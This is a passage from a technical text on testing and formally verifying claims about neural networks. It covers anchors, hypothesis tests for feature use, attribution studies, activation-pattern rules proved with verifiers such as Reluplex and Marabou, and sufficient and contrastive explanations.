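The left side is the rule's *precision*, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95. The rule's *coverage*, their term for support, is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it. On the square, the rule $x_1 > x_2$ has a coverage of one half and a precision of 6/7, or about 0.86, so it isn't an anchor for $(2, -3)$. If $D$ contained only inputs close to $(2, -3)$, the rule would have a precision of 1 and would be an anchor.

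For a model that classifies reviews, one anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad", which almost guarantees a prediction of "positive" whatever the other words are. The search for an anchor starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten most precise candidates, and it queries the model mainly about candidates that are hard to tell apart. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet the threshold with high confidence.

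Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what models would do on new inputs, or to answer "I don't know". After the students saw one anchor, 93 to 100 per cent of their predictions were right, depending on the task. After one explanation from LIME, an attribution method that fits a weighted sum to the model near one input, the range was 57.5 to 98.1 per cent. Students also made predictions less often with anchors, on 25 to 43 per cent of inputs compared with 54 to 89 per cent with LIME. The anchors seem to have helped mostly because students could tell when a rule did not apply. But an anchor for an input near the model's decision boundary can be too narrow to be much use. One prediction about a person's income needed a rule with nine conditions.

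An invariance claim is that changing one feature leaves the prediction alone. Write $x_{i \leftarrow v}$ for the input $x$ with feature $i$ set to $v$, and $D_S$ for the distribution of inputs in the stated set. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the claim is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_S}\big[f(x_{i \leftarrow v}) = f(x)\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The X-ray claim is the reverse, since it predicts that erasing the ink changes the label on at least half of the images.

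Monotonicity concerns direction. If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, then

$$x_i \le x'_i \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \le F(x')$$

A lender might require, for example, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. A counterexample consists of two inputs. In the toy network, going from $(0, 3)$ to $(1, 3)$ lowers $y_1$ from $-0.3$ to $-0.4$, even though the gradient of 0.5 at $(2, -3)$ might suggest that raising $x_1$ never lowers $y_1$. Raising $x_2$ never raises $y_1$, because it can only lower $h_1$ and raise $h_2$, and neither change can increase $y_1$.

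### Independence as a null hypothesis

Sometimes the question is whether a feature makes any difference at all to the distribution of outputs. Statisticians treat this as a null hypothesis, a claim of "no difference" that data may refute. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, wrote such a hypothesis for a single prediction. Let $\tilde{X}_C$ be an input that keeps the features in a set $C$ at their values in $x$ and draws the others at random from their distribution given those values. For a feature $j$ outside $C$, the null hypothesis is

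$$f(\tilde{X}_{C \cup \{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} f(\tilde{X}_C)$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". If $j$ is a patient's age and $C$ contains blood pressure and weight, the hypothesis is that knowing the age makes no further difference to what the model outputs.

To test it, one computes the output $t$ for a draw with the age held fixed, then $K$ outputs $t_1, \dots, t_K$ for draws in which the age varies too. The p-value is

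$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{k : t_k \ge t\}}{K + 1}$$

If the null hypothesis is true, $t$ is one more draw from the same distribution and is unlikely to rank near the top. Rejecting when $\hat{p} \le 0.05$ therefore rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time. The test needs at least 19 comparison draws, because with fewer the p-value can't get as low as 0.05. A large p-value does not establish that the model ignores age, because the test may have been too weak and this version checks only for features that push the output up.

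Teneggi and colleagues also related SHAP scores to the results of these tests. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, they proved that an expected change above 0.95 from revealing feature $j$ after those in $C$ is enough to expect a rejection at the 5 per cent level, and that one below about $-0.22$ is enough not to expect one. Values in between don't settle whether to expect a rejection. The SHAP score is the average of such changes, and a score above 0.975 is enough to expect to reject the hypothesis that the feature makes no difference whichever set $C$ is revealed first. In their example of a patient, the scores are 0.35 for weight, 0.30 for age, 0.20 for height and 0.15 for blood pressure. None of these is large enough by itself to show that the feature matters, though running the tests might still show it.

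Teneggi and Sulam (2024) later replaced input features with concepts that people can name, such as "stick" or "paws", and the p-value with a betting scheme, in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each new sample, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. The tester rejects the hypothesis at the 5 per cent level if the bettor's wealth reaches 20, and can stop as soon as it does. Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value until it falls below 0.05 would instead produce too many false alarms.

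Recent work has aimed at making such tests cheaper and applying them to larger models. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, replace feature $j$ with a typical value $v$, such as its average in the training data, and measure how much the model's error $L$ grows on each labelled test example:

$$\Delta_j = L\big(f(x_{j \leftarrow v}),\, y\big) - L\big(f(x),\, y\big)$$

The null hypothesis is that the median of $\Delta_j$ is zero or less, and we can test it by counting how often $\Delta_j$ is positive. The method needs no retraining and no model of how the features depend on each other. But it detects whether a feature helps the model predict correctly, which is narrower than whether the model uses the feature. If pen marks correlate with disease in the test images, they would count as a significant feature.

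*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) also compares errors with and without a feature's information, but draws the replacement values from the feature's distribution given the other features. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) applies this kind of test to large pretrained models for tabular data.

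### Questions, molecules and photographs

Three older studies turned explanations or suspected patterns into tests of this kind. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied Integrated Gradients to a network that answered questions about images with 61.1 per cent accuracy. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the network correctly answered "very", but most of the words had attribution scores near zero. It gave the same answer when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical".

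They then tested the suspicion on many questions. When they deleted every word except "color" from all of them, the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. It kept about 44 per cent with empty questions, using only the images, which makes the first result less striking. In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with an irrelevant noun that usually had a low score. The network still gave the same answer to 75.6 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

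They also put meaningless phrases in front of the questions. Three phrases built from high-scoring words, such as "in not a lot of words", together lowered accuracy to 19 per cent. Three built from low-scoring words, such as "tell me", lowered it to 46.9 per cent. The 19 per cent should be compared with this second figure, which shows how much harm any added phrase does. For a network that answered questions about tables, accuracy fell from 33.5 per cent to 3.3 per cent with the high-scoring phrases and to 27.1 per cent with the low-scoring ones.

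Mudrakarta and colleagues used the scores to predict which of another team's attacks would fail on a third network, which answered questions about passages of text. These attacks add a misleading sentence to the passage. The researchers expected more failures when the added sentence left out a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question. In 1,000 cases, 63 per cent of those attacks failed, against 40 per cent of the rest. The scores therefore helped predict failure, but not reliably in individual cases. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) reports that phrases chosen in a similar way also changed the answers of models that answer questions about images.

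In these cases the researchers had to rely on their own sense of which words should matter. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) removed this uncertainty in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* by inventing the rules themselves. They labelled molecules according to 16 rules, such as "contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl", and trained two kinds of network on the labels. Both were nearly perfect on held-out molecules. They then measured how well Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms named in the rule above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the amine rule, the scores were 0.7 and 0.6 for the two networks.

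A low figure could mean that the network had learned the wrong rule or that the attributions were wrong. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues altered the atoms with misplaced scores. The network's output for one molecule that satisfied the amine rule was 0.97. After a small change, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the output fell to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule whose attributions matched it poorly, which shows that these networks had learned something other than the rule. However, they chose the changes by hand and did not report a matching search for the rules with well-matched attributions, so the results do not establish how reliably a low figure indicates that a network has learned the wrong rule. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) describes the same combination of high accuracy and misplaced scores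 in other types of model, including logistic regression and random forests.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduces SPIRE, a method that starts from pairs of objects and doesn't need an attribution. SPIRE covers one object with a grey box and counts how often the model's prediction about the other changes. In photographs that contained both a tennis racket and people, hiding the people changed the prediction about the racket 63 per cent of the time. In one photograph, the model missed the racket when the person was hidden and still reported a racket when the racket was hidden, although a heatmap could have suggested that the person didn't matter.

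Plumb and colleagues checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the prediction about the other at least 40 per cent of the time. Statistics about the training data alone would not have revealed them. People were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in others, yet the model used the presence of people to detect toothbrushes. In separate experiments, models did not rely on some strong correlations that the researchers had put into the training data.

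Confirming a spurious pattern identifies what to repair. SPIRE then adds edited photographs in which the two objects no longer go together and retrains the model's final layer. With 29 patterns to fix at once, the improvement was small. Average precision, a measure of detection quality, rose from 46.2 to 47.3 per cent on test data balanced in the same way and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 per cent on the original data. The gain was much larger in a simpler task, telling runways from streets when the model relied on aeroplanes, where the figure on balanced data rose from 48.9 to 83.2 per cent.

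### How a test can mislead

A photograph with a grey box in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction might change because of the box rather than the person's absence. Plumb and colleagues checked this in two ways. Across all the pairs, hiding an object changed the prediction only 10 per cent of the time on average. In unedited photographs, the model detected 86.6 per cent of rackets when people were present and 41.2 per cent when they weren't. Neither check is conclusive, but the box alone is unlikely to explain the 63 per cent. The problem is more severe in chemistry, where deleting an atom can leave a molecule that could not exist, so someone who knows the subject has to rule out such edits.

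Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and never reads $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. With $C$ empty, SHAP-XRT compares outputs when $x_2$ is fixed with outputs when no feature is fixed. Fixing $x_2$ also fixes $x_1$, so the output distribution changes and the test can reject the null hypothesis for a feature that the model doesn't use. If $C$ already contains $x_1$, fixing $x_2$ changes nothing and the null hypothesis is true. Editing $x_2$ alone would show that the model ignores it, but would create inputs that never occur in the data. A claim therefore has to state whether it concerns what the model computes or what its outputs are associated with, because no single way of replacing a feature suits both.

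The last danger is that the person testing selects favourable results. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting pictures invites people to pick the examples that fit and leaves them free to decide afterwards which comparisons count. Selection can also mislead when claims are tested by sampling. A claim that fails on 5 per cent of inputs still has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing 59 draws. If someone tests 20 such claims, each on fresh draws, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent, and reporting only a claim that passed would make it look well supported.

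The remedy is to use one set of inputs to find or adjust a claim and another to test it, and to count every claim tried. A standard correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by the number of claims. With 20 claims, each must then pass 117 draws instead of 59.

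## Extracting properties from a network's neurons

Random draws can show that a rule rarely fails, but only a proof can show that it never does. For the toy network, the remaining candidate rule is easy to prove. It states that the network predicts class 1 for every input with

$$x_1 - x_2 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad x_1 + x_2 \le 0$$

The first condition makes $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$, which is positive, and the second makes $h_2 = 0$. The second layer then computes $0.5\,(x_1 - x_2)$, which is positive, and $-0.5\,(x_1 - x_2)$, which is negative, so $g_1 = 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2)$ and $g_2 = 0$. The outputs are $y_1 = 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2)$ and $y_2 = -0.5\,(x_1 - x_2)$, so $y_1$ is always larger.

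The two conditions mean that neuron $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ is not. The condition on $h_2$ came from working out by hand why $(4, 3)$ was a counterexample to an earlier claim, which would be impractical with hundreds of neurons. Gopinath and colleagues automated the search for such conditions in 2019. Their method looks for combinations of active and inactive neurons that occur with a given output, and passes them to a verifier.

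### Activation patterns

A ReLU neuron is *on* for an input if its output is positive and *off* if its output is zero. An activation pattern $\sigma$ lists some of the neurons with the state that each must have, and leaves the others free. If $N(X)$ is the output of neuron $N$ on input $X$, then

$$\sigma(X) \;=\; \bigwedge_{N \in \mathrm{on}(\sigma)} N(X) > 0 \;\wedge \bigwedge_{N \in \mathrm{off}(\sigma)} N(X) = 0$$

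where $\wedge$ means "and". The pattern is a valid precondition for a postcondition $P$ if $\sigma(X) \Rightarrow P(F(X))$ for every input $X$. Gopinath and colleagues compare a pattern to a path through an ordinary program. The branches that a program takes determine which instructions it runs, and the states of the neurons determine which linear formula the network computes.

A pattern is *closed* if, for every neuron it lists, it also lists all the neurons that feed into that one. The inputs that follow a closed pattern form a convex region of the input space, which means the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

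The proof goes layer by layer. A neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and it is on when this sum is positive and off otherwise. Fixing its state therefore imposes a linear inequality on the input. Once the pattern fixes the states in the first layer, each of those neurons outputs either zero or its weighted sum. Both are linear in the input, so the second layer's inputs are too, and each state fixed there adds another linear inequality. The same argument works for every later layer, and the points that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex region.

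The argument fails if the pattern leaves out the feeding neurons. In the toy network, $g_2$ is off at both $(-4, 2)$ and $(4, 2)$, but halfway between them, at $(0, 2)$, it is on with a value of 0.2. The inputs for which $g_2$ is off therefore don't form a convex region.

The complete list of states for one input is its *activation signature*. It is always closed, and the network computes a single linear function for all inputs that share it. This is why the gradient at $(2, -3)$ stayed exact until $h_2$ switched on. We can therefore get a property from any input with the desired output by combining its signature with the condition that this linear function gives that output. However, the property may cover very few other inputs.

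### Input properties and layer properties

Gopinath and colleagues extract two kinds of property. An *input property* has a closed pattern as its precondition, so it describes one convex region of inputs. A *layer property* constrains only the neurons of one hidden layer. The inputs that satisfy it can form many convex regions, up to one for each combination of the earlier neurons' states.

For the toy network, a layer property for class 1 is that $g_1$ is on and $g_2$ is off. The first condition alone is enough, because if $0.5\,h_1$ exceeds $0.2\,h_2$, it also exceeds $0.1\,h_2$, which keeps $g_2$ off. On a square centred on the origin, the layer property covers all the inputs that get class 1, while the input property with $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off covers about 58 per cent of them.

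However, the wider rule is less informative. In this network, $g_1$ is on exactly when the prediction is class 1, so the rule only restates the prediction. Gopinath and colleagues warn that this can happen when the chosen layer is too close to the output, and they leave the choice of layer to the user.

### Relaxing a pattern with a verifier

One of their two algorithms starts from a single input and removes as many conditions as it can. For $(2, -3)$, the signature is $h_1$ on, $h_2$ off, $g_1$ on and $g_2$ off. The verifier first checks whether this signature guarantees class 1. If it didn't, the algorithm would return the signature together with the linear condition on the output.

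Here the signature is sufficient, so the algorithm removes the conditions one layer at a time, starting with the last layer, and calls the verifier after each removal. The guarantee still holds without the conditions on $g_1$ and $g_2$. Removing the first layer's conditions as well leaves none, and the verifier finds a counterexample. The algorithm therefore restores that layer's conditions and tries removing them one at a time. Without the condition on $h_1$, the input $(-3, 2)$ is a counterexample, since both outputs are 0 and class 1 doesn't win. Without the condition on $h_2$, $(4, 3)$ is a counterexample. The algorithm therefore keeps both conditions, which gives the rule proved above.

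The resulting pattern is minimal, because removing any condition would break the guarantee. The search needs at most one verifier call per layer plus one for each neuron in the widest layer. For six layers of 50 neurons, that is at most 56 calls, whereas trying every subset of the 300 neurons would take $2^{300}$.

Each call to the verifier can still be slow, and calls tend to get harder as the pattern fixes fewer neurons. If a pattern fixes every neuron, the network is linear and the check is easy. The verifier may have to consider both states of each neuron that the pattern leaves free, so $k$ free neurons can mean up to $2^k$ cases. But a pattern that fixes nearly every neuron has little support. Gopinath and colleagues applied the algorithm to a small network for handwritten digits, with ten layers of ten neurons. One pattern fixed all 100 neurons and covered a single image, while another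 fixed 11 and covered 3,904.

### Learning patterns from data

The other algorithm uses data to find candidate rules and calls the verifier only at the end. It runs the network on many inputs, records which neurons in one layer are on, and notes whether each output satisfies the postcondition. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with five inputs to the toy network:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Class 1? |
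|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, -1)$ | on | off | yes |
| $(1, 0)$ | on | on | yes |
| $(0, 1)$ | off | on | no |
| $(4, 3)$ | on | on | no |
| $(1, -1)$ | on | off | yes |

A standard program then learns a decision tree, which splits the inputs by the state of one neuron at a time until all the inputs in each group have the same answer. Each path from the top of the tree to a group where every answer is "yes" is a candidate rule. The tree in the paper splits on $h_1$ and then on $h_2$, and gives the familiar pattern of $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off. Tree learning tends to produce short rules, which tend to have high support.

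A short rule can fit the data and still be false. A tree that split on $h_2$ first would stop at the pattern "$h_2$ off", because both inputs in the data with that state get class 1. The verifier would find a counterexample, such as $(-3, 2)$.

When the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm strengthens the rule by adding every neuron in the layer that has the same state for all known inputs that satisfy the rule. In this example, $h_1$ is on for both of these inputs, so the strengthened rule is again $h_1$ on and $h_2$ off, and the proof succeeds. The strengthened rule always covers the same known inputs as before. If the proof still fails, the algorithm fixes the whole layer to the states of one input, which can exclude most of the others. If that fails too, it discards the rule. One could instead add the counterexample to the data and learn a new tree, but this might take too many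 calls to the verifier.

### Rules for an aircraft system

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It takes the distance, angle, heading and speeds of two aircraft and outputs "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. They chose one of the system's 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. They had 384,221 inputs with known labels.

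Learning the trees took about 45 seconds per layer. One rule for "clear of conflict" at the fifth layer had a support of 109,417 inputs, more than a quarter of the data. The verifier, Reluplex, proved the rule within 5 minutes, but only after two rounds of strengthening, which left the rule with conditions on 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The support is for the rule before strengthening, so the proved rule may cover fewer inputs.

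They also broke this rule down into input properties. They extracted the distinct patterns from 5,532 inputs that followed the rule and proved all 3,600 resulting properties, taking an average of a minute each. Run one after another, the proofs would take 60 hours, and each property covers only about 1.5 known inputs. The layer rule takes much less computing per input covered, but a person can't learn anything about aircraft from a list of states for 48 neurons.

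High support was also limited to rules for the most common advice. The broadest candidate rule for any of the four turns covered 2,138 inputs, so an engineer who wanted to know when the network advises a strong left turn would need many narrow rules.

A layer rule can also speed up the proof of a requirement that people wrote beforehand. Suppose the requirement is that inputs in region $A$ get output $B$, and $\sigma$ is a layer pattern. Then

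$$(A \Rightarrow \sigma) \;\text{ and }\; (\sigma \Rightarrow B) \quad\text{together give}\quad A \Rightarrow B$$

Proving the first part involves only the layers up to the pattern, and a proof of the second part can be reused for every requirement with the same output. One requirement was that the advice be "clear of conflict" for distant intruders flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Proving it directly took Reluplex 31 minutes. With the strengthened rule, the two parts took 2 and 5 minutes, or 7 in total.

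For two harder requirements, the layer-5 pattern covered only part of the region, so Gopinath and colleagues split the proofs into many cases and ran them in parallel. A direct proof of one requirement had not finished after 12 hours. With the split, the first part took an hour and the longest remaining job took 2 hours 10 minutes. A direct proof of the other took 5 hours, while the split version took 6 minutes for the first part and 90 minutes for the longest remaining job. Because the jobs ran in parallel, these times do not measure how much total computing the split saved.

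### Making the rules readable

An input property is a set of linear inequalities, which is hard to read when each inequality mixes several features. Gopinath and colleagues therefore look for a box inside the region, with one range of values for each feature. To confirm that a box fits, they check each inequality at the corner where it is closest to failing. For the toy rule, the lowest $x_1$ must exceed the highest $x_2$, and the highest $x_1$ plus the highest $x_2$ must not exceed 0. The box $-1 \le x_1 \le 2$, $-5 \le x_2 \le -2$ passes both checks, so every input in it gets class 1.

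A linear-programming solver finds the box with the largest total width. For the aircraft network, one box was:

$$31{,}900 \le \text{distance} \le 37{,}976, \qquad 1.684 \le \theta \le 2.5133, \qquad \psi = -2.83$$

$$414.3 \le v_{\text{own}} \le 506.86, \qquad v_{\text{int}} = 300$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle to the intruder, $\psi$ is its relative heading, and $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ are the speeds of the two aircraft. Inputs in this box should get "clear of conflict". Domain experts confirmed that boxes like this one were valid and new to them. The rule is readable, but it covers only one heading and one intruder speed. Maximising total width allows such flat boxes. For example, if both toy inputs lie between $-5$ and 5, the widest box for the toy rule fixes $x_2$ at $-5$ and lets $x_1$ take almost any value.

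A box has a guarantee only if the pattern behind it has one. Gopinath and colleagues made some boxes from high-support patterns whose proofs had not finished after 12 hours, so these boxes are still candidate rules. They also used boxes to generate new images. The boxes from an input property gave digits that looked much alike, while those from a layer property gave the same digit in different handwriting.

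Their other way of making rules readable is closer to attribution because it finds which features of a single input matter. It fixes every feature at its value in that input, then frees them one at a time as long as a verifier can show that the pattern still holds. The features that remain fixed form a *minimal assignment*. For one aircraft input, fixing distance, angle and heading was enough to satisfy a "clear of conflict" rule with a support of 51,704, so neither aircraft's speed mattered.

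Such an assignment can differ from an attribution of the same prediction in which inputs it treats as relevant. Suppose that $-3 < x_1 \le 3$ in the toy network. At $(2, -3)$, fixing $x_2 = -3$ then satisfies both conditions of the rule for any value of $x_1$, so the assignment can omit $x_1$. Yet Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives $x_1$ a score of 1.0 out of 2.5. Both results are correct, because the score divides up the change from the baseline, while the assignment describes what happens when $x_1$ varies and $x_2$ stays fixed.

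### Prophecy

The 2019 prototype required users to edit its code and call the verifier themselves. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman turned it into a tool, Prophecy, that learns, tests and proves layer rules from the command line. Rules can also use conditions such as "this neuron's value is at most 5.02" instead of whether the neuron is on or off, so a decision tree can separate inputs more finely. Prophecy reports each rule's precision and recall on held-out data, where recall is the share of inputs with the desired outcome that the rule covers.

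To prove a rule for a class, Prophecy finds the training inputs that satisfy it and records the lowest and highest value of every input feature and every neuron in the layer. It then runs the verifier Marabou once for each other class, searching within these ranges for an input that scores higher for that class than for the rule's class. If any search finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the neuron values to those of a single input and tries again. If that also fails, it narrows the input features to that input's values too. This last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one known input, so a proof means little unless we know which attempt produced it. Even a proof from the first attempt covers only the ranges found in the training data, and inputs outside those ranges may also satisfy the rule.

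Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman give two examples for a network that classifies handwritten digits:

| | Rule for digit 5 | Rule for digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Thresholds on a layer of 10 neurons | On or off, in a layer of 32 neurons |
| Training images covered | 4,332 | 917 |
| Precision on held-out images | 100% | 94.7% |
| Recall on held-out images | 78.2% | 18.4% |
| Proof | Complete at the first attempt, in 15 seconds | Six of nine other digits excluded, in 20 minutes |

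For digit 2, Marabou proved that no input within the ranges gets a label from 4 to 9, but it timed out on labels 0, 1 and 3. A partial proof can still be useful to someone who only needs to rule out a particular misclassification.

The rule for digit 5 may be close to trivial, although it looks better on every measure. Its layer has ten neurons, one for each digit, so it is presumably the output layer. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to be below thresholds smaller than that, so only neuron 9 could still exceed neuron 5. If these neurons are the class scores, the rule is nearly equivalent to 5 having the highest score, which would explain both the wide support and the quick proof.

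### Patterns for a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) look for one pattern per class that spans all the layers. They call these patterns specifications, in the looser sense common in verification work. Their method, which needs no decision tree, lists a neuron as on for a class if it is on for at least a share $\delta$ of that class's training images, and as off if it is on for at most a share $1 - \delta$.

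Lowering $\delta$ makes the pattern stricter, which may seem backwards. With $\delta = 1$, a neuron qualifies only if it has the same state for every training image of the class. A lower value lets more neurons into the pattern, and an image must then match all of them. Adding up the results of Geng and colleagues for the ten digits in the 10,000 test images of MNIST gives:

| $\delta$ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern | Precision |
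|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 | 97.9% |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | 99.97% |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 100% |

Precision here is measured against the true digit. If a pattern provably guarantees a prediction, any image that follows the pattern but is labelled as a different digit must be either misclassified or mislabelled. Geng and colleagues consider some of the labels doubtful.

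With $\delta = 1$, which gives the widest patterns, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows the patterns of any two digits at once. The network gives such an input at most one of the two labels, so the two patterns cannot both guarantee their digits. With $\delta = 0.99$, they proved that no input follows the patterns of two digits.

They also proved that every possible input that follows the 0.99 pattern for digit 1 gets the label 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84 per cent. The share for all ten digits is 78 per cent, although their abstract gives the 84 per cent figure as the share of MNIST. This coverage is still much higher than that of proofs about small neighbourhoods of known images. Such proofs usually allow each pixel to change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two images of the same digit differ by more than that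 in at least one pixel, so a proof about one image's neighbourhood doesn't cover any other image.

The approach worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. No usable pattern existed with $\delta = 1$, and Geng and colleagues combined the stricter patterns with a limit on how far each pixel could change. With a limit ten times the usual one and $\delta = 0.9$, they provably ruled out one wrong label for three of seven images.

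### The search for smaller patterns

A pattern that lists every neuron with a consistent state includes many that the guarantee doesn't need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, compare three ways of removing them. One frees a single neuron at a time and calls the verifier after each. Another frees random groups of neurons together. The third uses adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network mislabels them. It keeps the neurons whose state in such an example differs from the pattern, since these may be what excludes it, and leaves the verifier until the end. These are the results for the digit 0 on a network with 1,024 neurons:

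| Method | Neurons listed | Verifier calls | Test images of 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern, $\delta = 0.99$ | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Random groups seem to offer the best trade-off, with most of the gain in coverage for about a twentieth of the calls. Geng and colleagues allowed 5 minutes per call, so freeing one neuron at a time could take more than 60 hours for a single digit. They also kept any neuron whose call timed out, so a minimal pattern might be smaller.

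Two things make these gains harder to interpret. The original pattern for digit 1 covers 70 per cent of the test images here, against 84 per cent in the 2022 paper, so comparing methods within one paper is safer than comparing them across the two. A pattern also counts as valid if the verifier has proved it only within a set distance of a reference image, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof for the whole input space.

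A smaller pattern can still be unreadable, because no one can take in the states of 480 neurons. Geng and colleagues leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work. A wide pattern may also fail to cover most of a class. For one region of the aircraft system where the advice is a weak left turn, neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.2 per cent of the region. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.4 per cent, and removing neurons from it raised this to 32.4 per cent, which left about two-thirds of the region without a guarantee.

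### How far proofs scale

The computation needed for proofs limits all of these methods, though verifiers have improved a great deal since 2019. For networks built from ReLUs and other piecewise-linear parts, a verifier can in principle always decide whether a property holds. In practice, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifiers often replace the exact calculation with bounds on the output, which are faster to compute but may be too loose to decide whether the property holds. The leading tools start with such bounds and split the problem into cases when they need more precision.

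*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares current tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, decided 3,108. The aircraft networks are now a routine benchmark. Checks of some of their properties originally took days or never finished, and the competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

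The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but the properties specified for it concern pixel changes to single images. A benchmark devoted to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, uses networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark includes transformers among image-generating networks of 500,000 to 68 million parameters, but these networks have only five inputs. One benchmark requires guarantees over a whole space of inputs, as the widest activation patterns do, but its networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

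The best tools can also still time out on medium-sized image networks. While preparing another benchmark, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six networks trained to be robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, the tool timed out on 5 per cent of the properties overall and on 14 per cent for one network.

Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list one wrong result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an early prototype. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, so the verifier's result can differ from the network's actual behaviour in cases very close to the boundary. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

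Extracting rules works on much larger networks than proving them does. Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for 8,192 neurons of VGG-19, a large image network, but no verifier could check them. Prophecy took 81 seconds to learn rules about right and wrong outputs from 263,168 activations per image in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Its main rule for right outputs had a precision of 100 per cent on the training images and 67 per cent on held-out ones. For models of this size, an extracted rule is still unproven and needs the same tests on fresh inputs as a claim drawn from a heatmap.

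## Proving which input features are sufficient

Someone debugging a single wrong prediction may only need to know which input features were enough to produce it, whatever values the others had, rather than a rule about neurons. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves credit for a 30-year-old with an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history. If the network approves everyone with a job and a good loan history, whatever their age and income, those two features are a sufficient explanation. Like an attribution, this explanation picks out features of one input, but a verifier can prove or refute that they are sufficient.

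### Sufficient and contrastive explanations

Let $x$ be the input, $c$ the class that the network predicts for it, and $D$ the domain, which is the set of inputs under consideration. The domain is usually a range of values for each feature. A set $S$ of features is sufficient if

$$\text{for every } z \in D:\quad \big(z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network predicts } c \text{ for } z$$

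A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the model's prediction on an input $x$ if every input that meets a precondition gets the same class as $x$. The precondition is that the input lies in the domain $D$ and agrees with $x$ on the features in $S$. The set of all features is always sufficient, because only $x$ itself then meets the precondition. The useful sets are *minimal*, meaning that dropping any feature breaks the guarantee. Much of the literature calls these abductive explanations. Because the guarantee concerns only the class, one explanation can cover both inputs that the model classifies with high confidence and inputs about which it is very uncertain (*Beyond Explaining Predictions*, 2026).

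A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction. Only one combination of new values within $D$ has to lead to another class, so most changes to those features may still leave the prediction unchanged.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A set $S$ is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If $S$ shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, changing that explanation's features can alter the prediction while $S$ stays fixed, so $S$ is not sufficient. Conversely, if $S$ is not sufficient, some counterexample agrees with $x$ on $S$, and the features it changes include a contrastive explanation that $S$ misses. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this duality in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. It also holds with the two kinds exchanged.

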